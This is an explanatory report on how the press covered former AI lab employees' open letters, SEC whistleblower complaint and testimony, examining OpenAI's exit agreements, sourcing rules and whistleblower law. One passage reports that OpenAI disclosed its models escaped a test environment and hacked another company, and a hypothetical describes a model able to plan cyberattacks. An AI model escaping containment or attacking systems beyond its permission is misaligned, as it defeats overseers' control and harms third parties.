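# Press coverage of former AI lab employees' open letters, whistleblower complaints and testimony

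## The speakers, their contracts and the terms on which sources talk to reporters

Since 2024, former employees of artificial intelligence companies have complained publicly about how their old employers handle safety and govern themselves. Most of them worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Some signed an open letter, while others went to a regulator, the Senate or a court, and most of the public will have met their complaints only through news coverage. The main statements, in order, are these:

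- 4 June 2024: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter, ask AI companies to let staff speak about risk.
- July 2024: news breaks of a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law.
- September 2024: former insiders testify at a US Senate hearing on AI.
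- 11 April 2025: twelve former OpenAI employees file an amicus brief, a filing by outsiders to a case meant to help the court, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.
- May 2026: former OpenAI insiders testify under oath when Musk's lawsuit reaches trial.
- 2026: employees whom OpenAI dismissed give their own accounts of why.

Before June 2024 there was very little of this kind under anyone's name. Much of the explanation lies in a contract.

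### OpenAI's exit agreements

In mid-May 2024, the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team resigned. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, also a co-founder and the chief scientist, left with a friendly message, while Jan Leike wrote only that he had resigned. Outsiders guessed at the reasons because hardly anyone who had left the company would talk.

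Piper (2024) had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff, and described it in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on the news site Vox on 17 May. It included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement clause) and a promise not to reveal the agreement itself (a non-disclosure clause). A former employee who cited the contract to explain their silence would therefore have broken it.

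Staff who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. Piper put its likely value in the millions of dollars. She could name one person who had refused, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left expecting to lose his. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the agreement would have stopped people from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of facts that were already public.

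OpenAI did not comment before Piper's story ran. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. People close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. His admission is strong corroboration because it came from the party with the most reason to deny the story.

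Altman also wrote that he had not known about the provision. On 22 May Vox published a second story, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, that made this harder to believe. Under a separation letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, departing staff had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Those papers contained the same 60-day condition and allowed the company to cut a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero. Altman's signature does not prove that he read every clause, so it remained unclear what he knew.

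They also showed how OpenAI applied the pressure. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, and company representatives pushed back when people asked for more time to find a lawyer. After one former employee held out and hired counsel, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be shut out of future tender offers. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could not sell their holdings on a stock exchange and could sell only in the occasional tender offers the company arranged. Someone barred from every tender offer would own equity worth millions on paper but have no obvious way to sell it, while the company could truthfully say that it had taken nothing back. When asked about this, OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price as everyone else.

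Most former employees gave in to the threat of losing their equity, according to Vox. That is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled anyone's equity, since a threat this large can work without being carried out.

OpenAI quickly retreated, saying it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed on 23 May that the release covered a majority of past employees. By 31 July OpenAI had told a group of senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former staff, according to a letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024). Outsiders had trouble confirming how many people had been released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a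 forum post from soon after the Vox stories, put the number of silenced former employees in the hundreds and noted that few had publicly confirmed they were free to talk.

The exit agreement does not fully explain why former employees so rarely criticised OpenAI in public. Leike criticised its safety culture publicly on 17 May, before the company had withdrawn any of the agreement's terms. That June, Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, argued that people at the leading labs had always been free to voice concerns about AI risk as long as they kept information confidential, in remarks reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. Achiam may well be right about AI risk in general, but the agreement specifically barred former employees from criticising OpenAI, and readers could find little such criticism before the middle of 2024.

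### What each kind of source lets a reader check

Former employees who are afraid to speak openly can still talk to reporters on agreed terms, which have fairly standard names. The Associated Press (2024) defines "on the record" as information that a reporter can use freely, quoting the source by name. "Background" means that the reporter can publish the information under negotiated conditions, usually describing the source's job instead of giving a name. On "deep background", the reporter can use the information but cannot attribute it to anyone, and "off the record" means that the reporter cannot publish it. The definitions differ between newsrooms. The Associated Press lets reporters seek off-the-record information from other sources, whereas a Washington Post memo (2004) ruled out using such material even for further reporting. Both organisations tell reporters to agree on the terms before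 the interview.

The phrase "anonymous source" misleads many readers. As the Online News Association's *Confidential sources* explains, the reporter nearly always knows who the person is, even though the audience doesn't. An editor usually knows too. Ashford-Grooms (2025) writes in *Who said that?* that senior editors at the US broadcaster NPR ask whether the source is in a position to know and what harm they would face if named, and that the story then has to give a specific reason for withholding the name. The Associated Press routinely wants more than one source when the sourcing is anonymous. These checks happen out of readers' sight, and the Washington Post memo acknowledges that an unnamed source asks readers to take an extra step of trust. Reuters (2015) tells its journalists that anonymous sources are the weakest.

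When reporters name a source, readers can look up what job the person held and when, whether they have told the story differently before, and what they stand to gain. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov was working at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, by the time he supplied a declaration with the April 2025 court brief. That doesn't make his account false, but readers would want to know it, and they couldn't have found it out if he had been described only as "a former OpenAI researcher".

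Naming a source makes that person answerable for a claim but does not show that the claim is true. The Online News Association warns that an honest source can be mistaken or misremember, and establishing whether a claim is true usually takes a second witness or a document. Guidance from the Associated Press standards editor goes too far in calling a report full of verifiable facts from named, authoritative sources "impossible to dispute".

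Readers can inspect the wording of a document if the outlet publishes it. A source who hands over a document may not need to appear in the story, and the Washington Post memo allows a relevant document to count as a second source. Public documents also make errors easier to catch. For example, the letter from Senator Warren's office credits the signers of the June 2024 letter with announcing that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". That sentence does not appear in the June letter, but it closely resembles what Kokotajlo had written about his own resignation. Anyone can find this mistake in a few minutes because the June letter is online, while hardly anyone could catch the same mistake in an account of a private conversation.

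Newsroom rules on anonymous sources and OpenAI's exit agreement together made it harder to report the kind of complaint that safety staff were most likely to have. The Associated Press accepts anonymous material only if it is information, not opinion or speculation. The Online News Association explains that a reporter can verify a fact, but the value of an opinion depends on who holds it. An employee's belief that OpenAI puts products ahead of safety is a judgement, even if facts lie behind it. A reporter following the rule would need a name to print it, and under the exit agreement an employee who gave a name would put their equity at risk. Newsrooms are looser in practice, as the Online News Association admits. Bloomberg, for instance, relied on one unnamed "person familiar with the matter" to report that some OpenAI employees bristled at the exit terms.

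### The gap in whistleblower law

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger. US law does not protect everyone who does this in good faith, and there is no single federal whistleblower statute. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for a new law, describes a patchwork in which private-sector workers are protected for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only breaches of the law. California's statute is the main existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies. It protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or within their company. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, it does not protect someone who discloses a serious public danger that breaks no law.

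Most complaints about AI risk are of this second sort. An employee may think that the company tested a model too hastily or spent too little on safety research, but in 2024 few if any US laws specified how much testing or spending was enough. Hilton and colleagues wrote in their letter that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

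Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose own safety evaluation finds that its new model, with some coaxing, will plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model anyway, with safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. An employee quietly reports the real results to a government agency and loses their job. After a disaster, an inventive prosecutor might find a way to argue that the company had broken the law, but nobody could be sure beforehand. That makes it doubtful that the employee would have any legal remedy, and an employee who knows this has a good reason to keep quiet.

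There are exceptions. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" public danger without identifying a violation of law, and railroad workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions. Securities law restricts agreements that discourage people from going to the SEC, which helps explain why the July 2024 complaint was about OpenAI's contracts rather than its models. California has since added SB 53, a law written for advanced AI, but Sayidali and colleagues object that it protects safety disclosures only above a "catastrophic" threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

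Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI workers and make contracts that waive those rights unenforceable. The second provision matters because an NDA can frighten employees even when a court would probably refuse to enforce it, since few want to be the test case. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and it was still pending in August. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that wider efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that September.

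As Bullock and Arnold read it, the bill would protect disclosures made inside the company or to the appropriate government officials, but not disclosures to the media. This is the most important limit for press coverage, and the bill would leave it in place.

### Four questions about each statement

Contracts, sourcing rules and the law all affect how far readers can rely on a complaint reported in the press.

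1. Who is named, and what do they risk? Of the thirteen people who signed the June 2024 letter, seven gave their names. All four who were then working at OpenAI withheld theirs.
2. Which claims can someone check, and who can do it? Anyone with a copy can check the wording of a contract. Only the company, or a partner with access to its records, can easily say whether it skipped an internal safety review. If the claim is that a company is "reckless", people can argue about it, but no record will settle it.
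3. How do headlines attribute and frame the claims? Attribution is the wording that tells readers who is making a claim, such as "whistleblowers say". Framing is the choice of what leads the story and what kind of story it is. Vox's first headline, "ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t", had no attribution at all, which was defensible because the reporter had seen the contract. Six days later Bloomberg's headline had OpenAI releasing its former staff, and the same affair had become a story about a company putting something right.
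4. Did the outlet follow up? Vox updated its first story as OpenAI's answers changed, and within five days it had gone back to test Altman's apology against his signature.

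## The June 2024 right-to-warn letter

OpenAI backed down in late May 2024 and freed most of its former staff to criticise the company, but it left their confidentiality agreements in force. They still could not safely support their criticism with examples from inside the company. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to change that.

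### The argument and the four requests

The signers grant that AI could bring great benefits, then list its risks: deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation, and loss of control over autonomous systems, which could end in human extinction. They cite companies, governments and experts who have already acknowledged these risks, rather than argue that the risks are real.

The signers argue that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with civil society. They say the companies also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and they doubt that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" can fix this. Many readers would have thought of OpenAI, whose nonprofit board had fired Altman the previous November, only for him to return within days.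 The signers conclude that, until governments step in, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from complaining to anyone but the company itself.

They therefore ask companies to commit to four principles. William Saunders, one of the signers, set out in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* what information each would free:

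1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism through vested equity. This covers opinions and facts that are already public.
2. They should set up a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Staff could use confidential information here, because it would go only to those recipients.
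3. They should support a culture of open criticism and let staff take concerns to the public as well, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. This covers confidential information of every kind.

Saunders defines a trade secret as technical knowledge that a competitor could use to copy a system, and confidential information as anything the company has not published. He imagines a company whose staff openly say among themselves that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee could not repeat that outside the company, even though it would not help a competitor copy the system.

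The signers do not accuse any company of a particular failure, describe an incident or ask anyone to delay a model. OpenAI's name appears only in the list of signatures, and the word "reckless" does not appear.

### Who signed

Eleven of the thirteen signers came from OpenAI. Five former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Two more former employees and four current ones signed as "Anonymous". The other two came from Google DeepMind. Ramana Kumar had left, while Neel Nanda still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Nanda was the only current employee of any of the companies to sign by name.

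Three well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter without being among its thirteen signers. Their support made the letter more credible, but they could not vouch for what happened inside OpenAI.

For the six anonymous signers, readers had to trust the organisers that these people existed and worked where the list put them.

### How six outlets reported it

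The New York Times reported the letter first, in an article by Kevin Roose, who interviewed several of the signers. The NZ Herald also ran his article. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) and VentureBeat reported the letter the same day, as did Barrabi's *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*, written for the New York Post's next print edition. Bennett and Hudgins covered it for PBS NewsHour on 5 June. The Verge's wording below comes from an unofficial copy of its article *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

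| Outlet | Description of the signers | Leading claim | Attribution | Company reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, in the NZ Herald | Nine current and former OpenAI employees; two from DeepMind also signed | OpenAI has a culture of recklessness and secrecy | "what they say is" | OpenAI statement and mention of its hotline; Microsoft disputes one claim |
| Axios | "More than a dozen" from OpenAI and DeepMind, about half anonymous | AI companies need more transparency and better whistleblower protection | The open letter "calls for" it | OpenAI statement, hotline and safety committee; no immediate response from DeepMind |
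| The Verge (unofficial copy) | Thirteen former OpenAI employees, six anonymous | Whistleblower protection is inadequate and AI companies stifle criticism | Former employees "say" and "warned" | None |
| VentureBeat | Eleven researchers from OpenAI and two from DeepMind | Companies should commit to four principles | Signers are "calling for" them | None to the letter; cites OpenAI's earlier promise on exit agreements |
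| New York Post (Barrabi) | Current and former staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic; further down, 11 of 13 from OpenAI | A reckless race could endanger humanity | Whistleblowers "claim" | OpenAI statement; no response from Google or Anthropic |
| PBS NewsHour (Bennett and Hudgins) | Current and former OpenAI employees | Companies are building AI with undue risk and too little oversight | The group is "warning" | None |

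All six attributed the claims to the signers in some form. They did worse at counting them.

The Times's count of nine OpenAI signers is two short of the eleven on the list. Roose may have added the five named OpenAI signers to the four anonymous current employees and left out the two anonymous former ones, though he does not explain the figure. He also wrote that the group "includes" nine, which is true of a larger group. The Verge's mistake matters more. Only seven of the thirteen signers were former OpenAI employees, and the Verge described four people who still worked there as having left. Readers often dismiss a former employee's complaint as a grudge, but they have less reason to do so when the person still works at the company and has a salary to lose.

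PBS left out the two DeepMind signers. VentureBeat counted the signers correctly but omitted Wainwright from its list of names, though it reprinted the full letter below the story. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction* (Robson, 2024) wrongly gave the total as eleven. *OpenAI, Anthropic & Google DeepMind employees warn about AI risks* (Verma and Tiku, 2024), a Washington Post story listed under that title on a human rights group's website, mentioned "current and former employees at Anthropic and Google's DeepMind". Only one signer had any listed tie to Anthropic, and he had already left. Reporters could have checked these details against the names and affiliations at the bottom of the letter.

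Some errors misstated what the signers had asked for or believed. Roose wrote that they wanted an end to non-disparagement and nondisclosure agreements, but they had asked companies to drop bans on criticism about risk and accepted that companies could go on protecting trade secrets. Robson combined separate risks, making misinformation and inequality seem to lead eventually to extinction, whereas the signers had tied extinction to losing control of autonomous systems. The New York Post wrote in a photo caption that the whistleblowers believed AI threatens humanity more than climate change does. That was roughly Hinton's view, as the article itself explained, and he was an endorser rather than a signer.

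### Where the recklessness came from

Roose's headline was "OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance", according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. The word "reckless" came from an interview in which Kokotajlo told Roose that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do anything a human can. In the same article, Saunders complained about an attitude of releasing things and fixing them afterwards.

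The Times had named people alleging recklessness and attributed the allegation properly, but it presented the charge as the group's, and at least one signer had not made it. Nanda wrote the same day, in a post that thezvi reproduces, that he had signed "NOT because I currently have anything I want to warn about" at his current or former employers, and that he had no specific criticisms of how they treated whistleblowers. He thought that any company trying to build AGI had to earn public trust, and that a protected right to speak up was a first step. He also particularly wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI, but outlets that described the signers as OpenAI employees left him out.

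Nanda's statement also makes TIME's headline, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public*, one of the strongest in the coverage, hard to defend. The signers had written that AI companies hold non-public information about risk and that not all of them could be relied on to share it. TIME turned this into an accusation against two named companies, although Nanda, one of the two signers from DeepMind, had said he knew of nothing to warn about there.

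Television coverage barely mentioned what the letter asked for. Bennett asked his guest, the NPR reporter Bobby Allyn, who was behind the letter and what specifically they wanted. Allyn, who had spoken to one of the signers that day, replied that they thought OpenAI was chasing profit and market share too aggressively. He did not mention any of the four principles. Bennett then quoted the line about human extinction and asked, to laughter, what these people knew that the rest of us didn't. Allyn called the danger a "theoretical academic exercise" and moved on to deepfakes. Viewers could easily have concluded that the employees had claimed secret knowledge of how AI could cause human extinction and then failed to reveal it.

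Some writers who repeated the Times story were less careful about attribution. Roose had written that insiders were blowing the whistle on "what they say is" a culture of recklessness. JL (2024), a blogger who posted a condensed version under Roose's name, dropped those four words and so presented the claim as fact. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quoted Roose accurately but introduced the letter as a warning by OpenAI safety staff about the company's culture.

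The letter's organisers were partly responsible for this coverage. A list of procedures is dull without a reason for wanting them, and the organisers supplied one. Kokotajlo gave the interview to Roose, and the New York Post quoted a statement in which he accused companies of "disregarding the risks". The organisers offered both a modest letter that people with different views could sign and a much harsher account of OpenAI from some of the signatories. Most outlets preferred the harsher account, though Axios and VentureBeat found enough of a story in the requests to lead with them. *OpenAI Employees Warn of a Culture of Risk and Retaliation* (Knight, 2024), published in WIRED, used both, with the accusation in the headline and the call for whistleblower protections in the line beneath it.

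The emphasis on recklessness helped OpenAI in one respect, because the company could answer that accusation without addressing the signers' requests. The Times, Axios and the New York Post all printed the same OpenAI statement, which said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. OpenAI also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline". The signers had asked for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation, and neither the Times nor Axios reported whether the hotline did. One of Saunders's examples of a bad process is a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing concern quiet.

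### What Kokotajlo risked

By refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, Kokotajlo risked losing vested equity that he told Roose was worth roughly $1.7 million and made up the vast majority of his net worth. AIWI gives a range of $1.7 million to $2 million and cites an 11 May LessWrong comment in which Kokotajlo said the equity was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

Kokotajlo ultimately kept his equity. According to AIWI, OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Vox's first story on 17 May, and it later promised former employees in writing that it would not cancel vested equity. The law professor Lawrence Lessig, who represented the group without charge, also referred to the restoration of Kokotajlo's equity, as thezvi reports. The threat to cancel the equity had therefore been gone for about two weeks when the letter came out. Roose accurately wrote that Kokotajlo "was prepared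 to forfeit all of it". VentureBeat wrote that he "chose to give up" his equity, which wrongly suggests that he lost it, and AIWI's account uses both "forfeited" and "risked". Some risk remained because, as Saunders pointed out, OpenAI had still not said whether it might bar critics from selling their shares.

News reports mostly gave the figure alongside the accusations and let readers draw the conclusion. Roose did not write that the money made Kokotajlo more believable, and in the same article he reported facts that might lead a reader to discount him: some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that critics accuse of promoting doomsday scenarios, and Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. Commentators were more direct. JL wrote that the employees' willingness to risk their finances and careers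 suggested they saw OpenAI's conduct as seriously dangerous.

Kokotajlo's financial sacrifice is good evidence that he distrusted OpenAI and cared about being free to criticise it, but much weaker evidence for any particular thing he said about the company afterwards. Few people would stake most of their savings on a complaint they didn't believe, but he risked his before making his accusations. In his May comment, he explained that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI in future and added, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet".

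### Critics of the letter

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, thought the accusations were thin. In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published on the day of the letter, he found only one specific complaint in the Times article. It concerned a Microsoft test of an unreleased model, and Microsoft denied it at the time. Newton noted the signers' explanation that their agreements forbade them to say more.

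That explanation has some merit. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI employee, listed what holds back criticism of AI companies. She put confidentiality agreements first because they rule out any criticism based on what someone saw inside. But outsiders can't test the explanation, because employees who know something alarming and can't repeat it look just like employees who know nothing alarming. Nanda had put himself in the second group. Barnes also listed pressures that no change to a contract would remove, such as the companies' informal power over researchers' careers and many researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

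Newton also complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to actual products and decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like. Confidentiality does not answer this complaint, because people can describe a good safety process without revealing secrets. Hilton came closest to addressing it in his own posts that day. He called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published plan for testing models for dangerous abilities, thorough, but asked what would happen if the testing team didn't get enough time to do its work properly. The public would have no way to tell, and an employee who noticed could turn only to OpenAI. The example is hypothetical, but it shows what sort of event the signers wanted people to be able to report. Later that month, the journalist Kantrowitz (2024) reached a similar view in *AI Employees Should Have a "Right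 To Warn" About Looming Trouble*, writing that the safety staff who had left OpenAI were uneasy about its processes and had not fled some secret breakthrough.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, expected the letter to warn about bias, misinformation and loss of control, as would anyone who had read the headlines first. He wrote in *The Open Letter* that he was baffled to find a letter about contracts instead, and he told the former employees to speak up now and accept the consequences. That is a demanding standard because, as Hilton pointed out, people who break confidentiality may face dismissal and a lawsuit.

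Joshua Achiam of OpenAI raised the most serious objection. He accepted that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form but thought the fourth principle "obviously crazy". He argued that it would let safety staff disclose confidential information at their own discretion, and that information from a leading AI laboratory can be dangerous in itself. He also predicted that it would backfire, because product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected those staff to go public later.

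Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, replied that colleagues had included her in discussions of product launches, knowing she might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Hilton described the aim more narrowly than Achiam had, as protection for people who disclose concerns "responsibly". Saunders gave an example of a good disclosure, in which an employee reports a concern through the company's anonymous process, hears nothing during a 30-day response period, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as possible. In his example of a bad one, an employee ignores a working process and posts a rant that includes intellectual property.

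Saunders's examples answer Achiam's objection only where a company already has an adequate process. The signers also wrote that until such a process exists, employees should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. They wanted people to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but the fourth principle lacks the third's exception for trade secrets. By the signers' own account, no adequate process existed in June 2024, so an employee could have read the fourth principle as permission to go straight to the press. "Carte blanche" was an exaggeration, but Achiam had found a real gap. thezvi, who broadly supported the signers, also thought the fourth principle went too far.

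None of the six reports in the table mentioned Achiam's objection. Only Axios and VentureBeat told readers that the fourth principle involved making confidential information public, so most readers would not have known there was anything to object to. The Times left the principle out, and The Verge and the New York Post reduced it to a harmless-sounding promise not to retaliate against people who speak up.

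In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which bans retaliation and states that staff may report to government agencies. AIWI objects that these protections may be voluntary rather than legally binding.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

Two years later, a far larger group of AI company employees signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026. A copy of that day's list, posted online by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers. About three-quarters of them (867) gave their names, compared with just over half in 2024. Of all the signers, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

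The bigger change was in who signed by name. In 2024, nobody working at OpenAI signed openly. In 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, did, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nanda and Ziegler, who was by then at Anthropic, signed again. Achiam also signed, and wrote in a comment that he hoped any new governance tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

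The 2024 signers asked companies to give up some power over their own staff. The 2026 signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", arguing that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, records that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. An employee who agrees in public with the chief executive runs little risk, so the 2026 letter does not prove that AI employees had become freer to criticise their employers. If anything, it is surprising that 267 people still withheld their names.

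Reporters had less trouble with the number of signers, which was rising by the hour, than with describing what the signers wanted. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) first said that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, and explained only in its second sentence that they wanted it to support the development of tools. Nolan's Fortune article, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), was more exact. It led with the number and seniority of the signers and said that they were not asking any company to slow down at the moment. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also noted that they had not called for a stop or a pause.

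The timing explains some of the stronger wording. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, and Altman was saying publicly that the pace of AI development might have to change. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presented the statement as part of these developments.

Some signers did want what CNN's headline described. David Clyde of OpenAI commented on the list that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, but Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. As in 2024, the shared text was milder than some signers' views, and this was deliberate. thezvi praised the drafters for wording that people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine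 Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the race towards superhuman AI, complained that the wording understated the danger.

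## The 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The June letter asked for new rights and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In July 2024, the press reported that other OpenAI insiders had accused the company of doing so. They stayed anonymous, but reporters obtained a document that set out their case, and it soon became public.

### The complaint and the letter

In June, the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto filed a formal complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. On 1 July one of its lawyers, Stephen Kohn, sent a seven-page follow-up letter to Gary Gensler, who then chaired the SEC, asking for an immediate investigation. Reporters saw the letter and it became public, but the complaint and the OpenAI contracts that the firm had submitted as evidence stayed confidential. The firm's press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges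 OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), did not clearly distinguish the two documents. It announced a leaked complaint but then explained that the complaint's details had to remain secret.

Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, described his side as "one or more employees or former employees", but most headlines used the plural "whistleblowers". Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) referred more carefully to "at least one whistleblower". The plural may well have been right, since The Washington Post (2024) interviewed a person it called "one of the whistleblowers".

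Kohn listed four violations in the letter:

1. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
2. Staff needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements broke securities law.
4. Staff gave up their right to whistleblower awards, the payments that the SEC makes to people whose information leads to a successful case.

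Nicodemus, the editor of the trade publication Compliance Week, also reported that the agreements required staff to notify OpenAI of any communication with regulators. Requiring notice is milder than requiring consent because the company can't refuse, but the company still learns that somebody has gone to the authorities. Kohn also told the Post that the agreements threatened staff with criminal prosecution under trade secret law, a claim that is not among the four in the letter.

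He asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing a non-disclosure clause, tell past and current staff about their rights, and pay a fine for each improper agreement. The letter refers to "prior NDAs", and Law360 noted that it was unclear whether any were still in force.

The letter provides limited evidence about OpenAI's own contracts, because the footnotes to its four allegations cite SEC orders against other companies. Those orders show whether the SEC has punished a particular kind of clause before, but a reader would need the contracts to see whether OpenAI used one. The third allegation is a partial exception, since Vox had already reported in May that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade people to reveal that the agreement existed. The Post, Reuters and Law360 all left that allegation out of their summaries, though it had the most published support of the four.

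### How an unenforced contract can break the law

Kohn's case rests mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), listed in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. The rule prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. It gives enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, only as examples. Getting someone to sign a contract is also an action, and it may impede an employee if the wording makes them think they need permission to contact the SEC, even if the company never tries to enforce it.

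The SEC first punished a company for such wording in 2015. KBR, an engineering firm in Houston, had required witnesses in some internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its lawyers' approval. In *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), the SEC acknowledged that KBR had not apparently stopped anyone from reporting a specific violation. The agency was also unaware of KBR trying to enforce the statement, according to the order quoted by JD Supra. It objected because the wording could discourage people from reporting violations. KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording, without admitting or denying the charges. In his own statement, Kohn claims credit for the first successful SEC case of this kind, also in 2015, so he knew this area of law unusually well.

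In later cases, the SEC penalised companies for terms much like the other clauses that Kohn said were in OpenAI's contracts. Legal Dive, a trade publication for company lawyers, pointed to two cases from 2023. Monolith Resources paid $225,000 over separation agreements that stopped people from collecting whistleblower awards, and the hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million for confidentiality terms with no exception for the SEC. In the same year, the games company Activision Blizzard agreed to pay $35 million in a settlement that covered, Law360 reported, a requirement that departing staff tell the company if a regulator contacted them.

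OpenAI could have argued that the SEC's settlements show only how the agency reads the rule, and that a court might read it differently. After the agency settled seven more cases, the lawyer Keith Paul Bishop questioned its power to bring them in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* OpenAI's status as a private company was probably a weaker defence, because the rule applies to any "person" and the SEC enforces securities law against private companies too.

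The rule is also narrower than most readers would have guessed from the coverage. It protects people who talk to the SEC about securities violations. It does not give an employee who thinks a model could help someone build a biological weapon the right to tell a newspaper. That employee would have a much clearer claim to the rule's protection if the company had, for instance, misled investors about the danger. To bridge this gap, Kohn argued that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made every federal agency responsible for reducing AI risks, which is a much looser argument than the one he made about the contracts.

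### From a senator's office to the newspapers

Kohn's firm credited the leak to a "Congressional source". The Post reported that someone had sent Congress a copy of the letter, which the paper got from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, a long-standing supporter of whistleblowers. The Post published its story on Saturday 13 July 2024.

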